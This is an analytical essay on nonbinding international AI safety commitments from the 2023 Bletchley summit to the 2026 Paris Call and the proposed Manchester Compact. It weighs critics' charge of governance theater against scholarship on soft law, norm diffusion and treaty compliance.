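# Governance theater and symbolic international AI commitments

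## What has been pledged, by whom, and in what form

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of declarations, codes and pledges on developing AI safely. Presidents and prime ministers agreed to them at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and chief executives did so at the White House. Almost none of these texts are legally binding. Critics call them governance theater, meaning public acts of governing that create an impression of control without changing what the governed do. Defenders reply that binding rules often begin as nonbinding commitments. This disagreement was already present at the first summit, in November 2023. In the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called voluntary commitments good but said they "will not be meaningful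 without more accountability".

### Terms

Lawyers distinguish hard law from soft law. Hard law is legally binding and includes statutes, regulations, and treaties that a state has ratified. Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes, that are not legally binding. A signer who ignores a soft-law commitment may lose reputation or face awkward questions at the next summit, but this does not in itself break any law. Soft law is also open to more parties than treaties, which only states and organizations of states can join. Anyone can sign a declaration, and some recent AI texts carry the names of both heads of government and chief executives.

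Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these change with every major release, a pledge about frontier AI has to define which models it covers. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited its promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Another version of the same pledge, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses the signing company's own most advanced model as the reference point. This standard also reaches less advanced companies, since even a firm that trails the leaders regularly releases models better than its own last one. Neither version covers models already on the market.

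A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise not to release a model that could until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched one at the 2023 summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Several of these bodies have since changed their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

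### The main instruments

Eleven non-binding texts, one treaty and one proposal make up most of the record.

| Instrument | Date | Signers | Addressed to | Central promise | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 22 May 2019 | 42 countries at adoption, more since | States, and organizations that build or use AI | Trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values | China, India, Russia |
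| White House company commitments | 21 July 2023 | 7 companies; 8 more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Companies | Test models for dangers, guard them against theft, help users recognize AI-made images and sound | xAI, all Chinese developers |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | Companies and other developers | Eleven actions to find, reduce and report risks | China, India |
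| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | States | Build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks and cooperate on them | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | States | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusion | China, India |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 by February 2025 | Companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks stay too high | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
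| Council of Europe AI convention (a treaty) | Open for signature from 5 September 2024 | 10 on the first day, including the US, the UK and the EU | States | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | China, India, Russia |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 11 February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | States | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | US, UK |
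| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 90 countries, including the US and China | States | Widen access to AI resources and support local innovation | Neither of the two leading AI powers |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Companies, governments and UN members | An appeal for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
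| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Companies | Internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies on the list of 10 November | States and companies | A common way to evaluate models, shutdown mechanisms and incident sharing | US, China, Google, Meta |
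| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | None yet | States | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Not yet open |

### What states promise and what companies promise

It matters whether a commitment addresses states or companies, because they control different things. A company can test a model or hold it back, while a government can fund research, set up a testing body or pass a law. The texts that states have signed among themselves mostly set out shared aims. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, every country present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies went further, accepting in a separate statement that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. The countries at Bletchley also backed a scientific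 report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

Later hosts widened the agenda, and safety took up less of it. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a New Delhi declaration concerned with sovereignty, access to AI infrastructure and innovation suited to local needs, and notes that it has no means of tracking whether signers carry out their voluntary commitments.

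Company pledges are more concrete, and their content has changed over three years. In the 2023 White House text, companies made eight promises. They would have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behavior before release (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what each major model can and cannot do. They also promised to research harms such as bias and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended all eight promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

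At the Seoul summit the following May, the companies' pledges shifted from testing to risk thresholds. According to a news report on the platform Nordot, each company would set out in a safety framework which risks it would deem "intolerable" and how it would keep its models from reaching that point. It would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the threshold. The companies were to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

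The Joint Commitment of September 2026 sets out how a company supervises itself, in four layers listed in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal progress reports, and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the White House said in early December that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control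 standards and board reviews.

Six weeks after the White House meeting, the Paris Call combined commitments from states and companies in one document. In the text given in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore covers models that are never released, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied only to major public releases. Policymakers commit to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

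The Call for Control, which Finland and Norway launched in September, is an appeal more than a pledge, and no leader promises in it to pass a particular law at home. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

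The Council of Europe convention shows what a binding commitment involves. The Council, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, spent about two years negotiating the text with its members and with outside states such as the United States. A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to become a party, and the convention cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The convention leaves each party considerable choice over how to deal with private developers, so binding commitments are not necessarily stricter on AI companies than nonbinding ones.

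Britain's proposal is the newest and least settled. In September Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Compact so far has four headings and no agreed text.

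### Who signed and who stayed away

Even official pages differ on who signed what, partly because hosts leave their lists open to new signatures. The Finnish page for the Call for Control lists 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries plus the Commission. The Finnish-language launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. A late signature or counting Finland twice could explain the difference.

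The Paris Call changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on the day of the meeting, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day, the Dutch government's version listed nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada's version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Dutch version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, add verification. For New Delhi, the figure of more than 90 comes from Hickok and colleagues, not from an official list.

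Only two of the texts, Bletchley and New Delhi, have both the United States and China among their signers, and these are broad statements of shared aims. Neither country has signed the texts in which governments ask for mandatory testing or promise shutdown mechanisms. Even when it has not signed, the United States has not always stayed out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November discussions in Paris. Instead of signing, the American government has dealt directly with American companies. Britain has changed its position more. It hosted the first summit, declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, was missing from the Call for Control when it came out, and then joined the Paris Call and proposed its own agreement.

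ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the first seven White House signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A second group joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). More companies also joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, most recently in February 2025, according to the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four company pledges: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the Joint Commitment and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the first three. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House in 2026. Chinese developers appear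 only on the Seoul list, where Zhipu was among the original signers, so the other three pledges leave out the makers of the strongest openly available models.

There are three main views of these commitments. The first is that they are governance theater, which lets leaders and firms claim credit for control they do not exercise and takes the place of domestic law. The second is that they build norms and institutions, and that some of them will harden, meaning they will turn from soft law into binding rules. The third is that signers promise only what they would have done anyway.

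## The case that AI summit pledges are theater

Critics who call summit pledges theater argue that people worry about AI and want to know that someone is in charge, and that a signing ceremony reassures them while requiring little of the signers. In the critics' account, the signers then look responsible, nobody checks what they do next, and demand for binding rules fades. The theory behind these claims predates the AI summits and comes from research on industrial regulation, schools, hospitals and human rights treaties. Some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

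### How a ceremony reassures

Public unease about AI is common. Only 8% of French people want AI to speed up, according to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a newsletter from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French think tank.

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman described how unease of this kind can subside when little has changed. He looked at American antitrust law and the regulation of utilities and other industries. Legislators passed these laws with great publicity, and agencies then enforced them lightly or in ways that suited the companies. Edelman argued that the laws had two audiences. The companies were few, organized and well informed, and they pressed for tangible benefits such as favorable rates. The general public was large, unorganized and unfamiliar with the details. It received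 symbolic reassurance that the threat was under control and stopped pressing, a response Edelman called quiescence.

Frontier AI fits Edelman's conditions well because the danger is alarming, few people can judge it for themselves, and a handful of companies have the staff to follow every draft. But part of his argument is awkward for critics of voluntary pledges, because his examples were statutes backed by agencies and courts. If he was right, binding law can be theater too, so turning a pledge into a statute does not by itself solve the problem.

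The phrase "governance theater" echoes "security theater", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized in *Beyond Fear* (2003). Schneier meant measures that make people feel safer without making them safer, such as having a guard in an office lobby glance at everyone's identity card. He thought some of these measures had value, because a visible gesture can bring people's fear back into proportion when it exceeds the danger. That defense does little for the summits if their critics are right that the danger is real and growing.

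### Legitimacy without inspection

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan's paper on organizations in general, explains what the signers gain. It argues that organizations adopt many departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them. Having these structures brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not the work improves. When the structures get in the way of daily business, organizations tend to keep them on paper and carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organization or state formally adopts and what it does.

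Organizations that depend on a gap between their stated policies and their practices avoid inspection, because an inspector would find it. Meyer and Rowan observed that these organizations keep their goals vague and count activity instead of results. Hospitals, for instance, promise to treat patients rather than cure them. Everyone involved assumes that the others are acting in good faith. By this reasoning, the lack of a reviewer in a summit declaration may be more than an oversight, because it lets signers gain legitimacy without changing what they do. This can happen without anyone lying, and the officials who drafted the declaration may believe in it.

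*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 paper by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but doing so contributes little to the rule's purpose. Suppose an AI company promises to test its models for biological risks. Skipping the tests would be policy-practice decoupling. It would be means-ends decoupling if the company ran every test and published the scores, but the scores revealed little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

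Bromley and Powell thought that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common as funders, regulators and the public demanded more audits and reports. Adding a reporting requirement may therefore fail to fix AI pledges. It makes a pledge harder to ignore, but a company can respond by producing documents with little bearing on safety.

In AI policy, critics had already made a similar charge of "ethics washing", which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible and delay regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made the charge in 2019 against guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission's expert group on AI. His job had been to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote that industry representatives objected to the term "red lines" and that the final guidelines left it out.

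### The paradox of empty promises

If the theater argument is right, a promise can do more harm than no promise, because it takes pressure off the people who made it. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui looked for this effect in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They followed about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999 and counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties each government had ratified. They measured repression on a five-point scale based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which cover political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Their statistical models controlled for other influences, such as wealth and democracy.

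Governments that had ratified more human rights treaties did not treat their citizens better, and often treated them worse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui proposed that many governments ratify as window dressing. Ratifying improves a government's standing abroad, and the treaty bodies have little power to punish violations. Other countries then find it harder to pressure a government that has formally accepted the standards, so repression can continue or even grow.

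The finding that promises make matters worse has not held up well. One problem is that repressive governments may have had stronger reasons to ratify in the first place. Another, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss found in work published in 2014 and 2018, is that human rights monitors had become stricter, so the same conduct earned a worse score in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Once Fariss corrected for this, governments that ratified more treaties had better records. The safer reading of the 2005 study is that ratification alone does not guarantee better conduct.

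It is also a study of treaties, which are binding and have committees that read states' reports. If governments could disregard those treaties, they can disregard a summit declaration more easily. But a declaration is also less useful to a government than a ratified treaty for deflecting criticism.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui themselves found that countries with more links to international nongovernmental organizations were less repressive, which favors the defenders of pledges. They argued that the treaties, though unenforced, had made human rights a standard that no government could openly reject. Activists could then hold governments to it and embarrass those that fell short. Their phrase "paradox of empty promises" means that governments that signed for show gave their opponents something to use against them.

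Campaigners have tried the same with AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments recognized their role in deciding which AI risks are too high. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reminded them of this in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* and asked them to take the first steps toward international thresholds at the next summit, in Paris.

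### Paris, New Delhi and the complaint of spectacle

The organizers of the February 2025 Paris summit had raised expectations. CFG noted that Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge, wanted to "move to concrete actions" rather than make more voluntary commitments. But *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an editorial in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely and called it a "pantomime of progress". The hosts promoted Mistral and other French companies, and moved the scientific report that countries had backed at Bletchley to a side event. The final statement was identical to a draft leaked the week before, even though experts had attacked that draft. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

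*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, offers one piece of evidence that nobody checks whether pledges are kept. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, which made it the natural occasion to examine them. Instead, participating organizations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks in hotels around the city.

The British and American refusals to sign the statement complicate this case, because neither government would have had much reason to refuse if signing had no drawbacks and always made a government look good. Britain declined partly because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", which is close to the critics' own complaint. The United States declined while Vice President JD Vance used the summit to argue for faster development.

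In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) criticized the summits as a series, describing "summit pageantry" and a "governance spectacle" in which symbolic gestures hide the lack of enforceable rules. Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, argued that governments and companies compete to write the rules, and that the many codes and declarations that result let companies pick the ones that suit them. Csernatoni thought voluntary commitments were important in the early stages of regulating a new technology, but objected that the summits kept producing more of them without moving on to binding agreements.

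Critics also objected to the declaration from the New Delhi summit, held a year after Paris. It has seven headings, which the organizers called chakras. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the text, more than any other word except "AI". The think tank found this strange, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all spoken in favor of international oversight within a few days of one another. It partly blamed the Trump administration, which had said it totally rejected global governance of AI.

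Yet a declaration that repeats the word "voluntary" 15 times is unlikely to mislead readers into thinking that governments have AI under control. The critics' best answer is that hardly anyone reads these texts, but the public sees the event. In New Delhi, posters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi hung every few hundred meters, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

### The Paris Call

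The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is harder for the critics to dismiss, because it is mainly about safety and its signers promised more than those in New Delhi. The text published by the Dutch government commits them not only to disclosure, shutdown and incident sharing, but also to early warning systems and a common framework for managing risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

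The wording leaves developers a great deal of room. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices and arrangements, so a company could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything. On incidents, the signers recognize the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The most demanding sentence commits them to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. This adds little where the law already requires compliance and nothing where an authority has no standards, but it could matter if an authority recognized a standard that was otherwise voluntary.

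CeSIA concluded that the Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. It is missing shared risk limits, since the signers did not agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. Each developer promises to have a way of switching a model off, but there is no common rule for when to use it.

CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, which predates the Call, explained the group's reasoning. It compared AI models with pressure cookers and bags of cement, which companies cannot sell in Europe until an independent body has certified them. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models evaluate their own products against levels of "acceptable risk" that they choose themselves. These levels differ between companies. For models that speed up AI development, OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold, according to CeSIA's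 project page on the funding site Manifund. Both companies signed the Paris Call, and neither has to change its threshold to honor it. CeSIA wants governments to set common red lines and an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

President Emmanuel Macron's announcement comes closest to creating the impression of control that the critics describe. In a post that day, which Stanciuc reproduced, Macron wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. He added that the aim was AI progress with safety "guaranteed" by each participant's commitment. But the United States took part without signing.

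France's record on stricter measures sharpens the contrast. Seven weeks before the Call, it had not joined the leaders who called for mandatory testing, and Le Monde Informatique noted its absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It had also supported an EU proposal to delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years, according to CeSIA. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, reported that Macron devoted an entire defense council to AI in October. The National Assembly had still not debated the cybersecurity bill on which companies' security obligations depend, almost two years after the EU's deadline. All of this came before the Call, so the Call cannot have caused it, but it does suggest that the French government found it easier to produce a declaration than a law.

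### Telling theater from weakness

A pledge that asks little of its signers is weak, but it is theater only if it also leads people to believe that someone has taken control when conduct has not changed. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, faulted the New Delhi declaration for lacking enforceable safety standards but added that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. They were meant to secure practical results, such as Britain's AI safety institute. By that standard, New Delhi was a modest event with a modest text, and calling it theater requires evidence that someone presented it as more.

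Four signs are visible soon after a signing.

| Sign | Why it matters | The Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Nobody can show that a signer is late | Signers want "immediate results" but set no date |
| No reporting | Broken promises stay hidden | Signers will publish evaluation findings, but nobody reviews whether they keep their other promises |
| No budget | New work needs staff and money | No sum for the framework, the shared repository or the alert system |
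| Credit taken at signing | Leaders collect the reward before doing the work | Macron announced commitments "from everyone" the same day |

Weak pledges of every kind often lack a deadline, reporting or a budget. These gaps make a change in conduct less likely and harder to detect, but they do not show that anyone misled the public. Credit-taking is more relevant to the charge of theater, although politicians announce nearly everything they sign and often have something to gain at home. The test is how much they claim, and a leader who presents a text as a first step claims less than one who speaks of guaranteed safety. The signs of theater can also change after the ceremony, as when the White House set dates for the audits in its September accord with AI companies.

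These signs only help predict whether a pledge will turn out to be theater. The charge is about conduct, so later conduct can refute it. For the Paris Call, good evidence against the charge would be a developer delaying or shutting down a model because of a shared evaluation, or giving outside evaluators access it had previously refused. A government could supply similar evidence by paying for the repository and requiring companies to use the common format. Publishing evaluation results would be weaker evidence, since a signer can publish a great deal without changing any decision, which is means-ends decoupling. Critics should say in advance which actions would satisfy them, because otherwise they can dismiss every new step as more theater.

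The case is weakest on the claim that pledges reduce pressure for rules, which needs a different kind of evidence. Some campaigners were clearly not reassured. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November, five days after the Paris Call, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty to stop the AI race. This fits Edelman's prediction that organized groups would keep pressing while the wider public lost interest. Testing that prediction would require asking the general public the same question about AI regulation before and after a summit, and comparing people who had heard of the pledge with people who had not.

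The Paris Call is less than a month old. Britain's G20 presidency and the next AI summit, both in 2027, will be opportunities to follow up on it. According to CeSIA, the summit's Swiss hosts intend to bring the discussion back to governance. By then the Call's signers will have had time to build the common framework and publish some results using it.

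## The case that non-binding pledges build norms and institutions

Defenders of the AI summits can accept that the texts are vague and unenforceable and still argue that international rules often start this way. In their view, governments that are not ready for a treaty can agree on a declaration, keep meeting and set up bodies to study the problem, and these steps make stricter rules easier to agree on later. The argument draws on older research into why states choose soft law, how norms spread between countries and why states break their promises.

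### Why states choose soft law

In their influential paper *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and political scientist Duncan Snidal start from the advantages of hard law. A precise, binding rule that an outside body can interpret makes a state's promise more believable, because breaking it has worse consequences for the state. For the same reason, hard law is slow to make. Governments bargain harder over words that will bind them, lawyers check each clause, and a legislature may have to approve the result. Soft law is easier to negotiate because a government can get out of a bad bargain with less harm to itself.

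Soft law also leaves governments more control and helps very different parties compromise. A government that wants strict rules and one that wants none may both accept a general statement, and each can then move at its own pace.

Abbott and Snidal's point about uncertainty applies most directly to AI. When nobody knows how a technology will develop, a binding rule may lock states into a mistake. A soft commitment lets them try an approach and revise it before they bind themselves. In the process they learn more and may change their minds about what they want. Many cheap models now exceed the capability threshold in the 2023 White House commitments, so a treaty with the same threshold would cover far more models than its drafters intended.

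The Council of Europe convention took about two years to negotiate. A month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summits may have saved years compared with building an institution the traditional way. They wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization.

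A looser format also made it easier to include China. According to Dennis and colleagues, the summits were the only AI forum outside the UN in which China considered itself a founding member. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' commitments at the same summit, which a treaty open only to states would not have allowed. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, an autumn 2024 analysis by the American think tank Brookings, describes Zhipu's signature as a likely "trial balloon" that would let Beijing find out what signing meant for its leading companies while the government itself held back.

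### How norms spread

A norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for a certain kind of actor, such as a state. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes the life cycle of a norm in three stages, with different people acting for different reasons at each.

In the first stage, people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the rule that armies must treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs act mainly out of empathy or conviction, and they need an organization to work from. It also matters who staffs that organization. For example, ecologists who wanted to clean up the Mediterranean persuaded governments to create agencies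 for the job and fill them with like-minded ecologists.

The second stage begins at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Others then follow quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, often without any pressure from their own citizens. Their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well regarded. Governments, international organizations and campaigners use praise and criticism to press them to adopt the norm. In the third stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm, just as few people today debate whether women should vote, and professional training and bureaucratic routine sustain it.

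Norms rarely start to spread quickly until about a third of states have adopted them. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 countries, then about a third of the total, to adopt it. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. In May 1997 it had the support of 60 states, again about a third, and in December 124 accepted a treaty banning the weapons.

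The summits and safety institutes give AI's norm entrepreneurs, such as Yoshua Bengio, organizations to work from. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits also strengthened safety teams inside AI companies, though outsiders can hardly check this.

Measured by number of states, however, AI safety is still in the first stage. The threshold of a third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states. The Bletchley Declaration came closest among the texts mainly about safety, with 28 countries. The New Delhi declaration passed the threshold, but its main subjects were access to AI and local innovation. Signing a declaration also requires less of a country than giving women the vote, which is what the suffrage figures count.

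Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China, where the leading developers have their headquarters. Defenders of pledges can take some hope from the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that norms can even spread because great powers oppose them. But giving up land mines protects a country's own people whatever the United States does, while restricting frontier models gives a country little protection if companies elsewhere keep building them, unless its market is large enough to change what those companies do.

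A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Research reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink suggests that norms against physical harm to vulnerable people spread especially well, particularly when few steps separate the cause from the harm. The catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers have not happened, and many would follow from a long chain of events. A norm against models that help people make biological or chemical weapons may do better, because linking a new norm to an older one helps it spread, and most states already reject these weapons.

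Finnemore and Sikkink look for signs of a norm in the reasons governments give for departing from it. The United States explained at length why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it had not recognized a norm against them. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President Vance argued for faster AI development instead of presenting the American refusal to sign as an exception, which suggests that the norm had little influence in Washington. President Trump came closer to the language of norms when he called the September 2026 accord "morally binding."

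### Why signers fall short

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both lawyers, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break treaties on purpose, whereas critics tend to treat a broken pledge as proof of bad faith. They reasoned that governments choose which treaties to join and help to shape the terms, officials follow established rules by habit, and states generally feel obliged to keep their agreements. They called the main claim an assumption because nobody can measure compliance across all treaties.

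Many failures to comply with treaties have been traced to ambiguous language, to a lack of money or expertise, and to the time that large economic changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help, and punishing them would not have produced the data.

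Chayes and Chayes recommended better ways to settle disputes over what rules mean, more technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state does. They also described "jawboning", in which other parties keep asking a government to justify its conduct. Once the government runs out of excuses, it has to comply or break the rule openly, and even powerful states find open violation uncomfortable. Scholars call this approach the managerial account of compliance.

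Parts of Chayes and Chayes's argument fit AI well. The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks are "intolerable", and regular meetings could bring those decisions closer together. In November 2024, GovAI and Britain's AI safety institute held a conference at which companies described their progress on safety frameworks, which resembles the kind of review Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Many governments also lack the staff to test frontier models and could learn from governments that have such staff.

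Chayes and Chayes's account fits the largest AI companies less well. These companies have money and experts, so they can seldom blame a missed commitment on lack of capacity, and competition rewards them for cutting corners. The account also concerns treaties, which are legally binding, unlike voluntary pledges.

Their example of oil tankers may be more useful. For years an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, which was hard to check at sea. In 1978 the UN's shipping agency began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was close to 100%. An AI pledge would also work better if outsiders could see whether a company had kept it. But the tanks themselves kept oil out of the water, whereas a company can publish a safety framework that doesn't prevent any harm.

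### What the summits' defenders claim and want

In a memo published just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Snidal and 28 co-authors credit the first two summits with the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments, the international scientific report and the national safety institutes. They also emphasize the regular schedule, which let one summit set a deadline for the next, as Seoul did for the safety frameworks.

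Some of the authors had a stake in the summits' success. Bengio chaired the scientific report, and two others worked at Google DeepMind. But support for the summits can coexist with objections to what they produce, since Charles Martinet, one of the main authors, was also affiliated with CeSIA, the think tank that later criticized the New Delhi declaration and the Paris Call.

Dennis and colleagues set three tests for the Paris summit, which makes their defense easier to check. They said Paris should secure the future of the series, engage senior figures from both the United States and China, and show progress on earlier promises. The series did survive, since India hosted the next summit and Switzerland will host another in 2027. The result on the second test was mixed, because senior Americans came but, of the two countries, only China signed. Dennis and colleagues had warned that without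 both powers the series risked "becoming a largely empty exercise". Paris did worst on the third test, since it left the safety frameworks to improvised side events.

Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to have more structure. They proposed a core track on the most capable AI systems for perhaps 15 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, with leading companies taking part. A second track, open to more countries, would cover AI in the public interest. They also asked for a small permanent staff, meetings between summits to track past promises, and hosts chosen two years ahead. But they worried that too many rules could lose leaders' interest, because leaders give a summit their attention partly for the chance to shape it around their own priorities.

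Brookings, which discloses Meta as a donor, considered the safety institutes the most concrete result of the process. It argued that a network of institutes would improve safety only if governments agreed on risk thresholds and how to test models. Two years later, the Paris Call still set no shared thresholds.

### Can the promise of hardening be tested?

If defenders of non-binding pledges are right, the texts should become more precise, new bodies should appear, and laws should start to use the pledges' language. The record on precision is mixed. Brookings found the Seoul commitments less specific than the White House ones on testing and on marking AI-made content, but credited them with adding risk thresholds. New bodies appeared quickly. By autumn 2024, Brookings named seven countries with safety institutes, though none of the institutes was a regulator.

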